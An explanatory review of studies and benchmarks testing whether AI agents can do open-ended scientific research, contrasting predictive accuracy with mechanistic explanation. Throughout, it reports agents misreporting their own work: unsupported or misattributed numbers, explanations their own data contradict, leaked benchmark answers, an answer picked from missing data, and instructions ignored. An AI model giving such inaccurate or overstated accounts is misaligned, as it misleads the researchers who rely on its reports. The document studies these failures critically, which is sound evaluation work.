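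This kind of error is hard to catch automatically. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file. Human labellers agreed with 92% of its certifications, but it certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were traceable.

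Misattribution also affects claims about mechanism. A paper that credits its new method with a result the baseline produced is wrong about what caused the result, and a reader who adopts the method won't get the result they expect. Correcting the number would remove that error, but it wouldn't show that the method works for the reason the paper gives. Alfaqeeh and colleagues state that a traceable number is not evidence that the experiment behind it was sound.

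How many papers pass depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions using Claude Opus 5.5 and the same rubric, 12 passed, compared with six under the official judge. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, which makes it less likely that the official judge, an OpenAI model, was simply favouring its own company's work. But the count of 114 failures out of 135 would probably have been lower with a different judge.

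### Two papers graded by people who had worked on the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used human experts in what it calls a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked people who had written that paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't have found the answer online or in its training data, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

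They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from the data a model has learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's question for up to six days with $3,000 of API credit, extra credit for graphics processors, and access to the web and to automated reviewers. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for more readable drafts.

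The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper scored 1, a strong reject. The graders found the literature reviews impressive, the initial hypotheses reasonable, and a few minor findings interesting. The agents also handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

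The researchers trace the rejections to five failings:

- **Poor judgement about what is publishable.** Both agents relied on small, synthetic or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, not by redesigning the experiments.
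- **Failure to backtrack.** The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a new one.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their API budget unspent. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Drift from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

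To check whether the scaffold had caused the mistakes, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The model made many of the same mistakes, including underpowered experiments and a lack of novelty. It also managed its budget badly, but in a different way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first attempt in one respect, by finding a dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally.

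Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. The core team says that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The automated reviewers had no such stake and raised many of the same criticisms, but they never saw a good paper, so they might have rejected anything. Readers can assess some of the criticisms for themselves, which is a better reason to trust the verdict. For example, the TabPFN agent tried six hand-designed statistics, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal of the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

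These agents started with more marketable claims, dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, and supplied a script that reproduced every result. They did not sacrifice truth for a high score, and their papers had integrity but were poor research. The TabPFN paper also wrongly claimed that its evidence ruled out a whole class of explanations, so a system can reach unsupported conclusions about mechanisms without optimising for performance.

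More recent models have also fallen short of a human standard when Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded them on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, on which the two leading models at the time scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

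### Whether these checks reach the mechanism

Some mistakes about mechanisms would survive a perfect integrity check. Maier describes agents in the 936-agent society that plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, the messages a server sends when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The errors had occurred, and a program checking the plotted numbers would have found them in the logs, but the agents were wrong about the cause. Such misinterpretation was common in that society. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof of no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the statistic was accurate.

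A good quality review sometimes tests the mechanism. Nguyen, for example, objected to an inference in the TabPFN paper, not to a number or the writing. *Into the Unknown* could also include the mechanism in its conditions for success, and several of its questions are about mechanisms. One is where a theory of interacting laser beams in a plasma stops predicting the results of detailed simulations, and which of its assumptions fails first. Another is whether the way people perceive large colour differences depends on separate channels from the eye's cone cells. A good answer to either would help explain how the phenomenon arises. Even so, 104 of the 135 submissions had an inadequate analysis or explanation, more than the 83 that missed a scientific target.

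Running the code can reveal more than reading the manuscript, because a reviewer can change one part of the process and see how the result changes. After the journal editor's warning about leaked answers, another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. When the agent removed the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. The agent had tested what produced the score by changing one part of the process, much as the biologists did when they studied bacteria with a broken repressor gene.

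This works best when the phenomenon is itself a computer program, as in machine-learning research. For the enzyme, rerunning the code would only confirm the slope of the line. A reviewer would need a new laboratory measurement to find out that the line was wrong.

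## Benchmarks that score prediction and explanation separately

A benchmark can include a test of the mechanism by requiring an agent to submit both a program that makes predictions and an account of how the phenomenon arises, then scoring the two separately. DiscoverPhysics does this in invented worlds, where GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after its explanations had stopped improving. Two benchmarks from October 2026 use more realistic material. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents research problems that scientists have only partly solved, and MechHypoBench (Xie and colleagues, 2026) hides known mechanisms in real datasets.

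### Three scores for twenty-six problems

EurekaBench has 26 problems: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. Geng and colleagues wrote them with ten scientists from these fields. Each problem starts from an observation that puzzled the experts. In one, two models of how heat and particles move through a fusion reactor called ARC agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two in the power they predict for the reactor. The agent can experiment on a simulator for up to four hours. It then submits a written mechanism, a program that implements it, and a log of its experiments.

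Each submission gets three scores:

- **Scientific constraints** are assumptions that specialists in the field take for granted. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether the mechanism contradicts any of them.
- **Predictive accuracy** comes from running the program on held-out data. Each criterion gives a number from 0 to 1, and the score is the average.
- **Scientific insights** are the share of yes-or-no questions for which a judge can derive the answer from the mechanism. There are 306 questions in all. The nine for a problem about Antarctic ice shelves cover, for example, why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. The judges may use the simulator but may not change the mechanism.

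If the mechanism satisfies every constraint, its combined score is

(accuracy points + insights credited) / (accuracy criteria + insight questions).

If an agent breaks any constraint, its combined score is zero. Suppose the ice-shelf problem had three accuracy criteria, and an agent scored 0.9 on each and earned three of the nine insights. Its combined score would be (2.7 + 3)/12, or 47.5%. The final score is the average over the two judges, so if only one of them found a broken constraint, the agent would get about half of that.

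| | Combined score | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems with a broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 |
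| Human solutions | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists on predictive accuracy, but in their overall results the best two agents score 1.4 points below the human solutions. Agents may well have done better than people on individual problems. The gap is much larger for insights, where the best agent trails by 27 points.

Accuracy predicted insight poorly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same accuracy but were 13 points apart on insight. GPT-5.6 Sol was 13 points more accurate than Kimi K3 but scored less than one point higher on insight. In astrophysics, the five Claude and GPT agents were within three points of one another on accuracy, but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

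Geng and colleagues ranked the seven agents on each problem, once by accuracy and once by insight. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated. The mean across problems was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.32). Leaving out ties, the more accurate of two agents had the lower insight score in 39.9% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if the scores were unrelated.

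The true connection is probably somewhat stronger, because a problem has only about twelve insight questions on average, and chance differences on so few questions would reverse the order of some pairs. The correlation is also positive, so it gives no sign that agents gain accuracy by giving up insight.

The constraint failures are harder to interpret because a problem counts as a failure if either judge finds a violation, so the totals of 10 to 17 include cases on which the judges disagreed. The constraint rule still has a large effect on the combined score. The human solutions broke no constraints, so their 63.7% must be a weighted average of 48.8% and 69.7%, with insights given roughly 70% of the weight. With the same weights and no constraint rule, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 44% and GPT-6 Astra about 35%. GPT-6 Astra comes close to Fable 5.1 in the combined score because it broke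 constraints on fewer problems.

### What the agents' logs contain

Geng and colleagues conclude that agents treat discovering mechanisms as an optimisation task. The scores alone can't establish this, because an agent that tried equally hard to predict and to explain, but was worse at explaining, would get the same scores. Better evidence comes from the experts, who read the logs of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra working on problems in neuroscience and plasma physics.

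Their clearest example is a problem called zigzag foraging. The worm *C. elegans* swings its head from side to side as it crawls, and the task is to explain how its nervous system uses the odour it samples on each swing to steer. Fable 5.1 wrote a model of the circuit with ten adjustable constants, which a numerical search then tuned to bring the model's voltages closer to the simulator's. In its submission, Fable 5.1 also explained how the worm steers. The reviewers thought the agent had adjusted the strengths of connections to match a target response and presented the result as a mechanism.

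Fable 5.1 never tested whether a worm with this circuit would steer. According to its log, the whole-body simulation needed 25 seconds of computing for each simulated millisecond, so one second of crawling would have taken nearly seven hours, and the agent had only four hours. GPT-6 Astra didn't run the body simulation either, but it wrote that claiming steering "would go beyond the observations". The missing test was therefore a smaller fault than Fable 5.1's confidence in an explanation it hadn't tested.

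Other omissions were avoidable. On the ARC problem, Fable 5.1 identified a numerical setting, the minimum diffusion rate for heat and particles, as a possible cause of one of its results. It could have lowered this minimum and rerun the simulation, but it did not.

The logs also contain good tests of mechanism. In another worm problem, GPT-6 Astra investigated why inhibition made a neuron respond less to a rhythmic input. One possible explanation was that inhibition lowered the neuron's voltage before the rhythm began. The agent added inhibition and strengthened an excitatory connection to compensate, which kept this starting voltage almost exactly the same. The calcium response still fell 36-fold, so the starting voltage could not be the explanation. An agent optimising only for fit to the data would have had little reason to run this experiment.

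On two of the worm problems, GPT-6 Astra submitted almost nothing. It reported that the task did not define the signals it was supposed to explain or specify which neurons produced them, and it described one submission as "a checkpoint, not a successful scientific or executable submission". On the same problems, Fable 5.1 chose the neurons itself and continued. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour doesn't look like an attempt to maximise its score. If its report was accurate, unclear tasks also explain some of the low scores in neuroscience.

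### Stating the goal and supplying the questions

If agents explain too little because nobody has asked them to, better instructions should help. Geng and colleagues tested this with Fable 5.1 on two problems, the ARC reactor and a worm problem called neural dynamics. In one condition, they added a statement of the goal, which said that a good mechanism is accurate, extends to new situations and opens up new research. In the other, they gave the agent the insight questions themselves.

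| Rise in the insight part of the combined score | Neural dynamics | ARC reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | +10.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Insight questions supplied | +32.5 points | +15.8 points |

The second row shows that Fable 5.1 explained much more than it normally did when it was told which questions to work on. The model and the simulator were the same, so at least part of its usual shortfall comes from choosing what to investigate, rather than from running experiments or interpreting them.

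Better instructions would not necessarily close the gap. The standard task already included instructions to find the mechanism and look for insights, along with a warning that an independent researcher would check whether the mechanism led to any. The goal statement mostly repeated this, which may be why it helped less. A list of insight questions provides much more than an instruction because it contains part of the discovery. Anyone who reads a question about why ice deforms differently under compression and extension learns that it does. Geng and colleagues similarly point out that scientists who have just met a puzzling observation don't yet know what insights its explanation will bring.

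The result also fits the argument about selection on a score, since the agent shifted its work towards the questions once they became a visible target. But the result comes from one model on two problems, and the figures depend partly on whether the mechanisms passed the constraints, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

### How far to trust the insight score

The insight scores partly reflect the judges' own work. In the main evaluation, a judge can take the agent's mechanism, run further simulations and work out consequences that the agent never mentioned. In a second evaluation, the judges had no simulator and counted only insights that the agent had reached itself, and Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. This drop overstates how much the simulator contributed, because the second evaluation also had stricter instructions. The agent had to have stated the insight and run an experiment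 specifically to test it, and two answers that rested on the same explanation counted once.

Both judge models were also contestants, so each graded its own submissions. Neither did well on insights, so there is no sign of favouritism, and the share of reversals was similar with either judge alone (41.8% and 42.8%). Leniency is a more likely problem, as Geng and colleagues report that the expert reviews suggest some automated verdicts were too generous. The fusion expert ranked Fable 5.1's work on the ARC problem above the other submissions they had reviewed but thought it closer to a master's student's than to a researcher's.

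Generous judges would understate the gap between agents and people, but the choice of questions would overstate it, because many come from the findings of the same scientists whose solutions form the human baseline. Others are open questions from their papers or suggestions from the experts, which is presumably why the human solutions don't score 100%. An agent would get no credit for discovering something the experts had not thought of.

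The four-hour time limit also favours the human solutions, which represent the current state of research on each problem. Agents still came close to those solutions on accuracy, so a lack of time could account for the gap only if it hurt explanation more than fitting. The whole-body worm simulation suggests that it sometimes did. Agents averaged 55 to 206 calls per problem, far below the allowance of 1,000 iterations, so they either ran out of time or stopped early.

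The simulators are imperfect stand-ins for nature. In the four problems about the human brain, the agent experiments on TRIBE v2, a neural network that predicts brain scans from video, sound or text. An agent could explain TRIBE v2 correctly and still be wrong about the brain. When GPT-6 Astra gave the network two recordings whose first 25 seconds were identical, the predicted responses differed within the first ten seconds, so sounds that had not yet played were affecting the output.

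Geng and colleagues blocked access to the original papers during the test, but the models might have seen them in training. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that agents can often answer correctly from prior knowledge alone. On 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell, Claude agents were correct 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then edited the files to remove the evidence for the right answer or make it support a different one. The agents gave a correct original answer and also responded properly to both edits in only 41% of cases.

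In one of these runs, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Recall is easier on closed questions about well-studied genes than on EurekaBench, where an agent must also supply a working program. If the models remembered some of the papers, their ability to discover the insights is lower than their scores indicate.

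### Simulated laboratories with a known answer

A benchmark doesn't need a judge model or a human solution if its designers create the mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented crystals whose properties affect one another and a resonance frequency through a random set of causal links. An agent studies records of earlier crystals, changes the properties of one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another. It also lists the causal links in a fixed format so that an ordinary program can compare them with the true ones. The links receive an F1 score, which is lowered by both wrong and missing links.

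With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases, but its F1 score for the links was only 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy was 80% and its F1 score 0.80. It could predict the frequency well despite a low F1 score partly because, in most of these worlds, the frequency is a weighted sum of its direct causes. An agent with enough records can therefore solve for the weights without learning how the other properties affect one another.

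Choosing the experiments seems to matter as well as having the data. When CausaLab gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative experiments on four-variable worlds, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but it recovered the links between variables less well than when it chose its own experiments. Agents that chose their own typically left about half of their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. Failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%, so some failures came from stopping too early.

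Prediction can also fail when the mechanism is right. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In five runs on a world with unusual drag, every agent's predictions passed, but only one agent found the altered exponent. In five runs on a world with unusual gravity, four agents found the exponent but only one made accurate long-range predictions, perhaps because small errors in the coefficients built up over many orbits. This resembles the enzyme formula that had the right structure but the wrong half-saturation concentration. The researchers had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, so the counts illustrate both kinds of failure but don't show how common either is.

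### A known mechanism in real data

CausaLab's crystals are much tidier than most scientific data. MechHypoBench keeps some of the untidiness of real measurements while still having a known answer, because a mechanism from a published paper generates the responses in an unrelated real dataset. To fit the two together, Xie and colleagues assign the dataset's variables to four roles:

- the driver, the factor whose effect is in question
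- the context, which may change that effect
- the history of earlier exposure
- the phase, or stage of the process

For a catalyst, these might be the reactant concentration, the catalyst's surface state and earlier treatment, and the stage of the reaction. The dataset supplies the combinations of conditions, including any gaps and groupings in the original measurements. The team adds noise to the calculated responses. They also replace terms that might trigger a model's recall of the source paper, which removes much of the recall advantage that Zhang and Li found.

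The test consists of pairs of conditions that differ in one role, and the agent has not seen the response to either condition. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, interprets the agent's hypothesis and estimates how likely the response is to rise, fall or stay the same. If the agent made these estimates itself, it could use patterns from its analysis that its explanation leaves out.

The 300 tasks draw on 244 papers in 14 fields and 150 datasets. Xie and colleagues sorted them by difficulty with a simple model that treats each factor separately. It gets one to three of ten comparisons wrong on the 120 easy tasks and six to ten wrong on the 180 hard ones. The obvious patterns in the data are therefore misleading on the hard tasks.

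| Source of the hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, described in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| The AI Scientist's idea stage, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Hypothesis that belongs to a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The two bottom rows are controls. A description of the right mechanism scores far higher than a description of the wrong one, so the score depends on the content of the hypothesis. Xie and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, each with and without a library of written guidance on scientific methods. On the hard tasks, ten of the twelve resulting agents scored between 28% and 34%, below the score for a hypothesis taken from a different task. The guidance made some agents faster but did not consistently improve their hypotheses.

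A mismatched hypothesis beats an empty one on the first score because it predicts a direction. A second score, where lower is better, depends on the probability that GPT-5.6 Terra gives to the right direction and penalises confident mistakes. On hard tasks, mismatched hypotheses scored 3.15, worse than the 2.00 for empty ones. Giving each direction a probability of one third would score 1.10. The best agent scored 0.93 on easy tasks but 1.32 on hard ones, so its submissions on hard tasks were on average less useful than an even guess.

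Missing or invalid outputs account for some of this. Agents had 30 minutes for each task, and between 11 and 86 of the 300 outputs were missing or invalid, depending on the agent. Xie and colleagues scored these as if the agent had given no hypothesis. If the best agent's missing and invalid outputs were spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, the hypotheses it submitted were right in between 52% and 64% of hard comparisons, well below 82.9%.

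An agent may not be able to reach 82.9%, because it has only the data, whereas whoever wrote that description knew the mechanism. Xie and colleagues kept only comparisons that they judged the data could support, and ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds checked that the tasks made sense. But no person attempted the tasks from the data alone, so it isn't clear how well a good scientist would do. GPT-5.6 Terra may also be better at interpreting hypotheses from GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the same model family, than those from other models. Two different mechanisms can imply the same directions of change, so a high score would not prove that an agent had found the right one.

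Workflows built for science did no better than a general coding agent. With the same underlying model and no written guidance, Codex scored 64.6% on easy tasks and 49.3% on hard ones, about five points above The AI Scientist. This comparison used only The AI Scientist's idea generator, not the whole system. AutoDiscovery, which searches for results that would most change a model's beliefs, ran on only 40 tasks because each required more than 100 model calls. It scored about 27% on both easy and hard tasks, while Codex scored 47.1% and 35.8%. Searching for surprising results may be poorly suited to explaining a whole dataset.

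Xie and colleagues also tested two kinds of help with two agents on 40 tasks. Telling the agents to record each finding, with its evidence and what would disprove it, raised their scores by about two points. Giving them summaries of how the response varied across conditions raised both agents' scores by 10.0 points, although the agents could have calculated everything in the summaries from their own data. As with the insight questions in EurekaBench, the agents gained a little from advice on how to work and much more from having part of the work done for them.

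MechHypoBench requires no predictions, so its agents had no accuracy score to pursue, but they still missed most of the mechanism on the hard tasks. A preference for predictive performance can't be the whole reason agents explain badly, since they also fail to find available evidence when explanation is the only goal.

Xie and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and neither benchmark has results for their successors. The gap between prediction and explanation varies between models. On EurekaBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy and 9.3 points higher on insights. GPT-6 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on accuracy and 3.5 points higher on insights.

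## Correct results with wrong explanations

In EurekaBench, judges compare an agent's explanation with what specialists already know. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) instead compared agents' explanations with their own data. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent's result held up when Eulig repeated the analysis, but the data contradicted the agent's explanation or didn't support it as broadly as the agent claimed. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

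### Two measures of early light

The agents had to determine whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons passing through ice. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and both give off a flash called Cherenkov light when they move through ice fast enough. Neutrino detectors record these flashes with sensors buried in the ice. Each agent could use Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter, to send 50 particles at a time past a single sensor 10 to 25 metres away.

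A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle to its path. Only light from a short stretch of the path reaches the sensor directly, so a tight group of photons arrives first. A smaller amount of light arrives later, from scattering and from electrons that the muon knocks loose. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second).

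A sound measure is therefore the share of photons that arrive very soon after the first:

f(W) = (photons arriving less than W after the first) / (all photons in the event).

It works best when W is about 1 ns. Three agents used a tempting alternative, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of the event's own duration.

| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within 1 ns of the first photon | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
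| Share within 1 ns of the first photon | 25 m | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At 10 m the relative measure separates electrons from muons well, but it does so because electrons produce more light. A typical electron event there has 114 photons, and a typical muon event has 14. Having more photons makes it more likely that at least one arrives very late and stretches the event. Suppose nearly all of an electron event's photons arrive within 20 ns and one arrives at 100 ns. The first quarter of the event is then 25 ns long and contains almost all the photons. A muon event with no such late photon might last 40 ns, so its first quarter is only 10 ns long and contains a smaller share of the photons.

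At 25 m both particles leave about four photons, so this difference disappears. In a larger pooled sample the order reversed, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons. The agents had explained the 10 m result by saying that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper leading edge, but the 1 ns measure shows that the muon has the sharper edge on the same events.

The 1 ns measure also stops separating the particles at 25 m, which Eulig attributes to the lack of light. The formula makes this worse, because the first photon always counts as within 1 ns of itself. With four photons the share can't fall below 0.25, which pushes the two averages together. The effect is small at 10 m, where leaving out the first photon would lower the figures to roughly 0.32 and 0.16, still a factor of two apart.

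### Four prompts and twenty-eight runs

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once each:

- **Open question.** The agent chose its own distances and measures.
- **Five-step procedure.** The agent had to plan its plots, run the simulations, refine the plots, write a section on what could be wrong, and only then draw conclusions.
- **Measure supplied.** The prompt gave the formula for the 1 ns measure and the physics behind it.
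- **Misleading background.** The prompt asked the agent to compare the early share with the standard deviation of arrival times. It stated, wrongly, that electrons should have the higher early share.

| Correct result, wrong explanation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
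| Misleading background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

None of the five Claude agents with the open question discovered the 1 ns measure. All five with the formula used it correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 m. Three of the other fifteen Claude agents chose a timing measure that worked across the distances, and all three had the misleading background. That background was wrong about the direction of the effect, but it specified what to calculate.

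The zero for the five-step procedure is less encouraging than it looks, partly because the agents offered no explanation for their final measure and so couldn't be counted as having a wrong one. All five Claude agents calculated an early share, but four tried only windows of 5 ns or more, which blur the leading edge. They found weak separation and switched to other measures, three of them to the total number of photons. That total separates the particles well at 10 m, but it is almost the same for both at 25 m, and it doesn't use arrival times, which the question was about. The agents preferred whatever separated the data best, even though nobody was scoring them.

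Of the 21 runs without the formula, 14 offered an explanation. Seven of those are in the table. An eighth, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, claimed near-complete separation at 10 m when its data gave an AUC of 0.56. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random event of one kind above a random event of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eulig classed this run as an ordinary failure because the result was wrong. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website counts four of the eight Gemini runs instead of three, possibly because an earlier classification included this run.

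The three open-question cases also depend on a judgement by Eulig. Each agent used the relative share as a secondary measure. The agents noticed that its separation faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly, so they correctly identified where it worked but gave the wrong explanation. Eulig reads "leading edge" as a claim about the underlying physics, though it could have been just the agents' loose name for the first quarter of the event. Eulig's reading seems fair because the agents went on to explain the leading edge by the shape of the shower.

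### Episode 19

Episode 19, one of the Claude runs with the misleading background, shows that an agent can respond to evidence at one step and disregard it at the next. The agent calculated the early share and found it was higher for muons, so it rejected the prompt's claim. The other four Claude agents with this prompt did the same.

The agent then recommended the standard deviation as the best measure. It wrote that the geometry of the muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 ns, and it dismissed the early share because its direction was supposedly not reliable. Its own table contradicted both statements:

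| | 10 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early share, muons | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.363 |
| Early share, electrons | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.338 |

The early share was higher for muons at every distance. At 10 m, where the agent's explanation implied the largest difference, the standard deviation was only slightly higher for muons (6.73 ns) than for electrons (6.52 ns). The standard deviation did separate the particles at 20 and 25 m, so the result was correct at those distances.

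*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* describes a similar case in simulated mechanics. The drag on an object grew as its speed to the power 1.6. An agent's own fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported ordinary linear drag because it was simpler. The linear law's errors on new data were 2% and 8%, within the 10% limit, so it would have passed a test of prediction alone. By contrast, an agent in a world with altered gravity noticed that the orbits were slowly rotating, rejected the familiar inverse-square law for that reason, and recovered the true exponent of 2.3.

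### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a test of explanations that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer:

1. Identify the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Derive a prediction from it for a neighbouring regime that the agent did not use as support, such as which particle will score higher at another distance.
3. Look up the data for that regime, or run the simulation there.
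4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued from the physics of particle showers that electron light is more spread out in time than muon light at all distances. Its data supported this at 10 m, where the standard deviation was 5.68 ns for electrons and 4.73 ns for muons. But at 20 m the muon light was more spread out, with a standard deviation of 10.25 ns compared with 9.10 ns for electrons, and the same was true at 25 m.

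This check flagged four of the seven cases. The other three came from the agents that used the relative measure, which they had not claimed worked everywhere. To catch these cases, Eulig calculated the 1 ns measure on the agents' data and showed that muons had the sharper edge. This second check works only when someone already knows the right measure, so it suits replications better than new research.

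A failed prediction counts against an explanation, but a successful one doesn't establish it, because a wrong explanation can make the same prediction. The straight line fitted to the enzyme data correctly predicts that the rate rises, so it would pass a check of direction at any concentration. Only a prediction of how much the rate rises would show that the line is wrong. Similarly, in episode 19 the predicted order of the two standard deviations at 10 m was right, but the predicted size was wrong. Whether an explanation passes a check therefore depends on how precise a prediction someone derives from it.

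A failed prediction is also weak evidence when the data are noisy. Another Gemini 2.5 Flash agent claimed that a muon's long track gives its light the wider spread in time. The check flagged the claim because muons had the narrower spread in the agent's run at 25 m, 8.04 ns against 8.89 ns. But muons had the wider spread at that distance when Eulig pooled all the runs, so the claim would have passed with a larger sample. The agent's explanation was still wrong, for a reason the check did not test. Removing the latest 5% of each muon's photons cut the standard deviation at 10 m from 7.2 to 2.6 ns, so the spread comes from a small fraction of late photons, not from the length of the track.

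Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven cases shows only that the checks fit those cases. The study covers one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the explanations. The Gemini agents also ran in a different scaffold from the Claude agents, so the study can't separate the effects of model and scaffold. Eulig therefore claims only that these failures exist and doesn't estimate how common they are.

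### How often agents ignore evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures on a much larger scale, running agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks mainly require following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents, or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the problem DENDRAL was built to solve. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all now old.

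To study the reasoning, the researchers turned 626 of the traces into diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the models under study, labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement or commitment, and linked steps that depended on one another. A program then searched the diagrams for patterns. It counted evidence as ignored if no later step was linked to it, and a hypothesis as revised if another replaced it after contrary evidence.

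By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. In 53% they made a claim that they never tested. They brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis in only 7%. The results differed considerably between models:

| Share of traces with at least one case | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
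| Belief revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that overlooked one result in twenty at random would leave at least one unused in 64% of traces with twenty results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and revised its beliefs most often, yet it also had the most traces with unused evidence, perhaps because it made more tool calls. Unused evidence was more common in procedural tasks (82%) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%), and an agent following a procedure can often ignore a file listing without harm.

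The labelling probably exaggerated the problem too. The labelling model was given only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss links between a result and the agent's much later use of it, and it was told to leave out uncertain links. Three experts reviewed 25 of the diagrams and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they apparently checked what the model had drawn, which would not reveal missing links.

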